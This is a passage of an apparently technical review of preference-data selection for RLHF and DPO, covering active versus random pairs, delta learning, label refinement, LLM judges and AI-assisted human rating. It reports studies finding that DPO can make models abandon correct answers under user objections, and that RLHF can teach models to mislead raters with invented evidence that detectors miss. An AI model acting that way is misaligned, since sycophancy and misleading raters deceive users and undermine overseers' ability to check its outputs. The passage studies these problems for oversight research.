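*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection over random selection when both methods updated the policy continually with DPO. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied scores, so it favoured clear differences over near-ties. The experiments trained small models with four judges: GPT-5-mini and the reward models Skywork, Beaver and DeBERTa. The same judge supplied the training verdicts and measured the win rate. The table shows how often the trained models' responses beat the starting model's on prompts about harmlessness, averaged over three runs. In each cell, the first figure is for random pairs and the second for active selection.

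| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |
| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |

Each method did better in six of the twelve cases. Active selection led by more than 18 points in three cases, all of them ones where some of the random runs had collapsed. In those three cases, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average with random pairs but by less than one point, if at all, with active selection. A collapsed model could still have a high win rate. In one collapse, Gemma 2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate under the Beaver reward model rose above 70%. Active selection seems to have made some fragile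 runs more stable, but with GPT-5-mini, the strongest judge in the table, it gave all three models a lower win rate than random pairs did.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample is good enough because the policy's own responses already provide varied and relevant pairs, and a well-trained model needs only light steering. Their selection rule may also be part of the explanation. It favors pairs with large implied gaps, which tend to have predictable verdicts that carry little information. Shen and colleagues included a similar rule among their eight, and it did worse than D-optimal design. Oh and colleagues tested only this one rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show that random choice would also match selection by disagreement.

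Another reason to expect smaller gains when all the responses are strong is that p(1 − p) varies only from 0.25 to 0.235 at gaps between 0 and 0.5. If every pair in the pool has a gap in that range, choosing the most uncertain outcomes increases the information per verdict by at most 6%. Any larger gain has to come from finding responses with different features. Responses from one well-trained policy may have few such differences, which would limit the gain from any selection rule.

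These comparisons also depend on where the verdicts came from. Asghari and colleagues used verdicts that became noisier as the gap narrowed, as did Han and colleagues in their simulations. In their tests on Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun used human verdicts, and so did Han and colleagues. Most of the other tests used automated judges. A reward model that always picks the response it scores higher is, by its own standard, as reliable on a gap of 0.01 as on a gap of 5. The reward models in the studies by Oh and colleagues and Shen and colleagues appear to have worked this way. The sentiment classifier in the film review experiments would have too, if Han and colleagues labeled pairs as the original DPO project did. GPT-5-mini can be inconsistent on close pairs, but its errors don't necessarily increase as the gap narrows the way human errors do.

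Noise-free verdicts make close pairs look more useful than they would be with human raters. Choosing pairs with large gaps helps partly because people make fewer mistakes on them, so noise-free verdicts also put the rule that Oh and colleagues tested at a disadvantage.

Whether active selection is worthwhile also depends on the rater. Each round took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs, a twentyfold increase that Oh and colleagues consider hard to justify. That is reasonable if an automated judge supplies verdicts cheaply. But if each round sends dozens of pairs to lawyers at about $4 per comparison, three extra minutes of computing would be a small part of the cost, and needing even modestly fewer verdicts could pay for it.

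### Choosing the rater together with the pair

A pair that teaches little when a crowd worker judges it may teach a lot when an expert does. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score every combination of pair and rater, then choose the best one. In the Fisher information matrix, a verdict from a rater with discrimination β contributes

β² p(1 − p) v vᵀ

where p is now σ(βΔ). On a near-tie, an expert with β = 2 is again worth about four ordinary raters with β = 1. On a pair with a gap of 2, however, β²p(1 − p) is 0.07 for the expert and 0.10 for an ordinary rater. The expert is still more likely to pick the better response, but the choice is so predictable that it says less about the weights.

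If both raters cost the same, the expert's verdict is more informative whenever the gap is below about 1.7. If the expert costs three times as much, the expert provides more information per dollar only when the gap is below about 0.65. A developer who follows this calculation would send the closest pairs to experts and the rest to ordinary raters. The calculation assumes that the expert's advantage is the same for every pair, as do many of the methods that Liu and colleagues review. Their own method, dual active learning, lets a rater's reliability vary with the type of prompt and uses D-optimal design to choose the prompts and raters together.

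All of these methods require an estimate of each rater's β. If developers base that estimate on how well raters agree with one another, the method may send the hardest pairs to people who share the majority's bias. It may also send fewer pairs to careful raters with unusual tastes, because a model with a single set of weights would treat their verdicts as noise. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should first decide whose preferences they want to estimate, such as the average user's or a particular group's.

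Estimating β also requires some pairs that a selection rule would normally exclude. To spot careless raters, developers need to include some pairs whose outcome they already know, even though the reward model learns almost nothing from those verdicts.

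## Pairing responses with a clear difference in quality

Selection rules usually skip a pair whose winner is already known, because labeling it would barely change the reward model. Such a pair can still be good training data for the policy. If one response is obviously better, the label is almost certainly right and may not require a rater. Some developers therefore train on contrastive pairs, which they choose or build so that one response is clearly better.

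### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if it already writes better than both. Imitating a weak response tends to make a stronger model worse. But when the weak response is paired with an even weaker one, the model may be able to learn what makes one better than the other and improve its own writing in the same way.

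They tested this with the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing three headings with three left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The increase therefore came from the difference between the responses. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better but not how many were enough, so it wrote far more than any reader would want.

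Geng and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chatbots. Its developers had collected responses from large models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one in the same family, without having anyone judge the pairs. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

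| Training pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several larger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original on average, but some results differed greatly between tests. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a mathematics test where the starting model scored 31.2, so part of the improvement in mathematics may come simply from learning from a stronger model. The results for following precise instructions are better evidence for the hypothesis, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, below the starting model's 71.3, yet training on its responses raised that model's score to 78.6.

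Model size was an imperfect guide to quality, since GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of the labels. But replacing the labels with GPT-4o's judgments gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9, so training the student evidently didn't require every label to be right.

### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting items into two classes. Each item is a list of d random numbers, and its correct class depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A model is a direction in this space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let α be the cosine of that angle. A perfect model has α = 1, one that guesses at random has α = 0, and one with 80% accuracy has α = 0.81.

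Two teachers label every item, and training makes the student favour the better teacher's label over the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, their effects cancel. On average over many items, the student therefore moves towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse teacher's. The useful part of this movement is proportional to α_c − α_r, the difference between the better and worse teachers' cosines. This difference is positive even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

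The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. Training initially improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀s

where α₀ is the student's own cosine and s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's existing error. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. Training must also stop before the teachers' errors build up.

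The researchers' formula gives about 1,600 dimensions as enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% to improve a student with 80% accuracy. That number rises to about 164,000 if the teachers' accuracies are 70% and 69%, or to about 480,000 if the teachers stay at 70% and 60% but the student is already 95% accurate. These are sufficient conditions, so training may work with fewer dimensions, but the guarantee is much weaker when the teachers have similar accuracies or the student is strong.

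The assumption that errors point in random directions is also doubtful for language models. Models from the same family learn from similar data, and every pair in the dataset comes from the same two models. Differences between those two models can therefore add up across the dataset, even if they are unrelated to quality.

### How good the preferred response needs to be

Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on responses from all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved as the average quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses came from a model about as good as Tülu, better preferred responses added little.

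Only two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest model and the rejected ones from another strong model (72B over 32B and 72B over 14B). DPO increases the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected response's falls faster. Both probabilities fell in this way on these two datasets. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid both the preferred and the rejected responses, all of which were better than its own.

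Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the preferred response mattered more than the rejected one. Starting from the same Tülu model, they used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt from worst to best, and trained on different combinations. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length. The starting model scored 12.7.

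Improving the preferred response from the second worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst. Lowering the rejected response from the second best to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5 when the preferred response was always the best. In a separate test with identical preferred responses, widening the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 points added just 0.8.

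If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 1.34 means raters would pick the better response 79% of the time, so even the small gaps were not near-ties. Both studies therefore found little benefit from widening a gap that was already clear. The choice of test may explain much of their disagreement about the preferred response. Improving the preferred response added more than 10 points on AlpacaEval in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, but only about one point on school mathematics, while Geng and colleagues averaged results across 11 tests.

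Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that DPO would reach if training ran to its optimum and the two responses in each pair were independent samples:

π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) × [π_w(y given x)/π_l(y given x)]^(1/τ)

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities that a response appears as the preferred and the rejected one, respectively. The formula contains only their ratio, so two weak sources can still provide a useful signal. The exponent strengthens that signal. With τ = 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its likelihood relative to a response equally common in both rises by a factor of 1,024.

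### Searching for large gaps among 30 models

A fixed pair of models gives a wide gap in quality on some prompts and almost none on others. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a large gap on each prompt. They generated responses from 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and used an ensemble of 20 small networks to predict each response's score and its uncertainty. A selection rule then picked one pair of responses per prompt for an LLM (Qwen3 235B) to judge, and the team updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

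Two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs of responses with a large gap in estimated quality. DRTS randomly draws a plausible score for each response from its uncertainty range and selects the response with the highest score, then draws again and selects the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB selects the pair whose scores could differ most within their uncertainty ranges. The researchers compared these rules with four fixed rules and three from research on dueling bandits, using the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each rule, they trained one policy with DPO and a separate reward model.

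The table shows the judge's average scores for the responses, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model, in points out of 100. The policy gain is an average across four benchmarks, and the reward-model gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
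| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four, with another of the four | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Least certain outcome (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Strong response and its toughest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

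The four rules that produced wide gaps gave by far the best policies. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but the policy learned little from pairs of excellent responses. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 pairs from random choice or the bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from the full original dataset. The method reduces only the number of verdicts needed from the judge, since it still needs 30 responses to every prompt.

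Much of the policy gain came from AlpacaEval. Without it, the average gain falls to 8.3 points for DRTS and 3.6 for random choice, so DRTS's advantage is smaller but still clear. The reward-model results are less certain. Across five random seeds, the reward-model gains averaged 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the result for random pairs from a single run. The policy gains held up much better, averaging 11.4 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

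The advantage also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points and DRTS gave 18.1. With IPO, another relative, the gains were 12.3 and 15.8. Close pairs may therefore be a particular problem for DPO, at least with these settings.

The LLM judge limits what these results show about human preferences. It scored each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and agreed with 62.7% of the choices in a set of human comparisons. Each score was an average of the marks from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave each mark, so it could pick a winner even when both responses would have received a 5. On the closest pairs, small differences in score may have had little to do with quality.

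The experiment most relevant to strong responses varied the pool of models. DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. With only the 15 largest, each with at least 27 billion parameters, it gained 1.7. A rule that selects for large gaps helps little when every available response is strong. This may also help explain why Oh and colleagues found so little benefit from a similar rule, since they drew all their responses from the policy itself.

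### When the gap teaches something else

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using delta learning in a major open model. For the reasoning model, all the preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and all the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the ordinary chat model, the developers combined pairs of this kind with pairs judged by an LLM, and the combination worked better than either kind alone.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made the 7-billion-parameter chat model more likely to abandon correct answers. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Training on the delta pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone had less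 than half the effect of the full dataset.

The larger Qwen model gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, the rate at which the student gave in fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no examples of giving in in the training data, and chosen responses were no more agreeable than rejected ones. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not help. The student apparently learned a general difference between the two models from many pairs that looked harmless.

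A fixed pair can also teach differences in style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a superficial feature, such as the use of bullet points, would predict the preferred response:

accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

where p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' responses that have the feature. If the preferred model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the other in 50%, bullet points predict the label 55% of the time. That sounds harmless, but the formula from Pan and colleagues shows how DPO could amplify it. With τ = 0.1 and no other difference between the models, a policy that started out using bullet points half the time would end up using them 98% of the time. Real training stops well before this optimum, but every pair pushes the policy the same way.

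In the data that Curci and colleagues generated, Qwen3 4B's responses were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting could perfectly separate the preferred answers to school mathematics problems from the rejected ones. Policies trained on responses from a single pair of models did consistently worse than those trained on judged responses from many models. A small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the judged data and lost 0.1 when trained on data from single pairs.

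This conflicts with the success that Geng and colleagues reported, and the reason is unclear. Their data may have contained fewer shortcuts. The preferred responses in their best dataset were about 9% shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student could not improve simply by writing more. The two teams also trained different models on different prompts.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which response to prefer. This improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, though all four still did worse than with judged data. Drawing from more models makes it less likely that one model's habits will always appear in the preferred responses, but it doesn't remove habits that stronger models share, such as giving in to users' objections.

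### Why near-ties and large gaps can both be right

D-optimal and near-tie selection are used to estimate scores or settle which response is better. Training on contrastive pairs uses each label as a direction in which to move the policy, so different pairs are useful for it.

Suppose a developer collects one verdict on each of 100 pairs from raters with β = 1. If every gap is 2 points, raters will prefer the better response in about 88 pairs and the worse one in 12, a lead of 76 with a standard deviation of about 6. If every gap is 0.2, the expected split is 55 to 45, a lead of 10 with a standard deviation of about 10. A policy trained on the second set has a fair chance of moving in the wrong direction.

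Pairs with a large quality gap are still poor for estimating scores, because their outcomes are predictable. The results from Melikidze and colleagues fit this explanation. Choosing the pairs with the least certain outcomes produced a fairly good reward model but one of the worst policies. Always preferring Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The fixed pair gave the policy a reliable direction, but it did not train a reward model to score responses from other sources.

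*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) makes a related argument about DPO. In its theory, the ideal rejected responses differ from the preferred ones in the same way that the policy still needs to change, so neither a large nor a small gap is good in itself. A weak policy may need to learn the difference between a muddled answer and a clear one, while a policy that already writes clearly needs to learn something else.

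### Whether large gaps can teach the order of excellent responses

Training eventually depends most on how the best responses are ranked. Contrastive pairs can teach that ranking indirectly if the features that separate excellent responses also vary among weaker ones. For example, if some pairs differ mainly in clarity and others mainly in completeness, enough comparisons will show how much weight raters give to each, and those weights can be used to rank two excellent responses that nobody has compared.

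This fails if the two features always improve together. Suppose the larger model's answers are always one point clearer and one point more complete than the smaller model's. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same gap of 2 as weights of 1.8 and 0.2, so no number of such pairs can distinguish them. If one excellent answer is a point clearer and another is a point more complete, they are tied under the first set of weights, but under the second, raters would choose the clearer one 83% of the time.

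The student also can't learn a distinction from contrastive pairs if it never appears in them. If neither small model can write a proof good enough to contain a subtle gap, the student won't learn from their responses how to avoid one. And as in the example of bold headings, a feature that improves a poor response may harm an excellent one when taken further. Finding the best number of headings would require comparisons on both sides of that number, where the differences in quality are small.

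None of these studies directly tested whether policies trained on large gaps learn to rank excellent responses correctly. Higher benchmark scores show that a policy gives better answers, but not that it can tell two excellent ones apart. The closest evidence is that the reward model trained on the fixed Qwen pair performed poorly, which suggests that a wide gap alone is not enough.

Geng and colleagues also suggest creating a gap by deliberately damaging existing responses. For example, a developer could change "cold water" to "hot water" in the excellent wine-stain answer. The two versions would differ greatly in quality but have the same length, tone and format, so a policy could not learn the preference from style. The method works only for faults that someone knows how to introduce, and any unnoticed fault in the original answer would appear in both versions.

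## Supervising models whose outputs raters can no longer tell apart

Someone who deliberately damages an excellent response knows which version is worse. Developers don't know this about two responses from a strong model, and if raters split 50 to 50, developers can't tell whether the responses are equally good or one contains a fault the raters can't see. Only the unseen fault does much harm, because training on the raters' verdicts can reinforce it.

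### Telling equal quality from an unseen fault

Planted errors can show how well raters detect faults. A developer takes some correct proofs, breaks one step in a copy of each, and mixes the pairs of intact and broken proofs in with the ordinary pairs. Suppose two raters judge every pair, and each picks the intact proof 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of ordinary pairs with a similar fault in one proof, but on only 50% of pairs with equally good proofs. An overall agreement rate of 58% would then suggest that about a fifth of the ordinary pairs contain such a fault. If raters pick the intact proof only 60% of the time, they would agree on just 52% of pairs even if every pair contained a fault, so their agreement rate would reveal little about how common faults are.

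The method works only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as natural ones. Many annotation projects already include questions with known answers, but mostly to catch careless raters. One such question asked whether desalinated drinking water probably came from a sea or a lake. A rater who answers this correctly may still miss an invalid step in a proof.

A second test is to give the same pairs to raters with more time, more expertise or access to the source documents. If their verdicts clearly shift to one side, the original raters probably missed something. If they also split evenly, the responses are more likely to be equally good, although both groups could have missed the same fault.

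Later outcomes, such as whether a stain comes out or a program crashes, can reveal faults that nobody noticed while reading. But people usually try only one of the two responses, and chance affects the result. If one set of washing instructions works 90% of the time and the other 80%, a developer would need to assign about 200 people to each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The outcome of pension advice might take decades to appear.

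### When training rewards answers that only look right

If raters miss certain faults, a policy trained on their judgments may learn to produce more of those faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote Python programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

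| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

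After training, the outputs were more convincing but hardly more correct. Arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves, became more consistent and cited invented evidence that readers found plausible.

A later check of the code cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

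Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used Arena votes, giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they left the text out again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the other changes also mattered. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments.

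*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They defend withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that real raters often have no time to check a long source. That setup fairly represents a fault raters don't see, and it therefore limits the finding to what RLHF teaches when the reward contains very little information about correctness. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original experiment exaggerates the effect.

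In the original study, Wen and colleagues also found that a detector can catch planted errors but miss those that arise during ordinary training. The detector they tried worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on their own models.

### Using comparisons to correct the training examples

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on comparisons between responses. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote the example answers for a larger model, and a second version of it compared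 the larger model's responses.

The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing harmful requests. Models with 2 or 7 billion parameters supervised models with 7 or 70 billion. After fine-tuning on the small model's examples, the larger model did better than the small one, but worse than it would have done with correct examples. DPO on the small model's comparisons then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

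The alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorized.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace examples where the supervisor prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident verdicts and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
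5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the corrected dataset, and repeat.

The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems when the 2-billion-parameter model supervised the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on new answers paired with existing examples | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
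| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The middle row shows that DPO benefited little from the kind of pairs refinement used, so the choice of pairs does not fully explain refinement's advantage. Three variants of DPO, including two designed for noisy labels, also ended between 33.9% and 35.3%. Methods for noisy labels often assume random errors, whereas a weak supervisor repeats the same kinds of mistake.

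Ye and colleagues trace DPO's failure to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A weak penalty let the policy learn the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to a starting model that had already learned errors from the examples. Refinement avoids this tradeoff by starting afresh each round, so the model can change a lot without being pushed further and further toward a mistaken preference. The comparisons still mattered, because replacing examples without them made performance worse.

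Even DPO's modest results depended on keeping only the 15% of verdicts in which the supervisor was most confident. After one round, accuracy was 36% with those verdicts alone and 32% with all of them. Near-ties probably made up a large part of the discarded verdicts.

A smaller study tested people under time pressure. Some workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and others had up to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest, and another replaced this answer with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement improved the model over two rounds, while DPO levelled off. The results most resembled the simulations with poor examples but reliable comparisons, so the workers comparing answers could apparently still recognize the better one.

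Refinement needs supervisors who choose correctly more than half the time. If they can't see the remaining faults, refinement will replace examples at random or according to style. The gains were modest, and the experiments did not include RLHF with a separate reward model. Geng and colleagues had improved strong models with pairs from weaker ones, but they could rely on the fact that the larger of two models is usually better. In the refinement experiments, the weak supervisor had to judge the stronger model's own answers.

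### How much human labelling an LLM judge can save

An LLM judge can rate far more responses than people can. Its biases need not be fatal if developers use some human labels to measure and correct them. Suppose people score n responses as right or wrong, and the judge scores those responses and many others. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is then

average judge score on the other responses + average of (human score − judge score) on the n responses

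If the judge is too generous by five points, the second term subtracts about five points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many human labels this can save. With the best weighting of the two sources, and however many judge scores are available, each human label becomes worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better when people score a random sample and each score is simply right or wrong. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's scores match the correct ones no more often than the evaluated model is right, and at least half the time. The judge can then save at most half the human labels.

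Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, each label is as informative as only 1.25, even though the judge's average score matches the model's true accuracy.

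The same formula applies to comparisons, with a score of 1 when the model's response wins. For two closely matched models, the win rate is near 50%, so even a mediocre judge can agree with people more often than that, and the proof's assumption fails. But the general formula still limits the savings. If the judge and the people each favour the two models equally often, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so saving more than half the human labels requires agreement above 85%. With the 66% agreement that *GDPval* found between its automated grader and experts, a team would still need about 900 human verdicts instead of 1,000.

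High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can score a model up to 15 points too high or too low, so its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if they differ by more than 30 points. The bias can also grow as the models being judged improve. Suppose a judge grades two-choice questions against its own answers, and several newer models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. The judge counts each of those additional correct answers as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score.

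In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the maximum saving stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. It was often well below half on the multiple-choice questions. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped somewhat.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each human label worth up to four labels used alone. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that may gain this advantage by running explicit checks before reaching a verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting responses in the estimate.

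All these corrections need correct labels. If the people who provide the labels also miss the fault, the corrected judge will reproduce their error more precisely. A judge with consistent preferences, like the one in the story study that almost always preferred the reasoning models, also cannot represent people who disagree with each other.

### Giving raters evidence instead of a verdict

Developers can instead use AI to help people notice more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people.

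The people were still useful where the checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Of nine kinds of help tested on these difficult sentences, only one clearly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations but left out the checker's reasoning and verdict. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right and left it about the same when the checker was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

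Combining votes also helped more when raters had evidence. Five independent raters who are each right 69.3% of the time would produce a correct majority about 83% of the time. Without evidence, the majority was right only 71.3% of the time, which suggests that many raters missed the same things or that some sentences were much harder than others. With evidence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

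In a later round, practice had raised unassisted individual accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters worse overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger as over-reliance, where a persuasive explanation leads raters to always defer to the assistant.

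Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this problem across a much wider range of tasks. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. Some of that potential gain may be luck, since random guesses on two-answer questions would correct about half of the model's errors.

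One form of help gave raters up to three possible answers from the model, with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on items the model got wrong by itself, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the model was confident about. Human accuracy on items the second model, Gemini, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With either form, raters did better on items the model got right.

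Assisted labels are more dangerous as training data than their overall accuracy suggests, because model assistance made human errors and model errors more alike. It improved raters' discrimination where the model was already right and reduced it where human judgment was most needed. Choosing between human and model answers recovered little of the potential gain. Across 260 combinations of data and settings, even the best selection rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

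The two studies are compatible because Shi and colleagues showed raters possible answers, while the most successful help in the DeepMind study left the answer out. The newer study selected items that were difficult for models, and its team did not treat differences between groups as proof of the help's effect. Asking raters for a verdict before showing them any help might preserve more of their corrections, but neither study tested this.

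### Letting two models argue

A critique points out possible faults in a response, so the rater only has to check them. But a critic can miss faults or invent them. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an earlier system for finding errors in code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the system alone.

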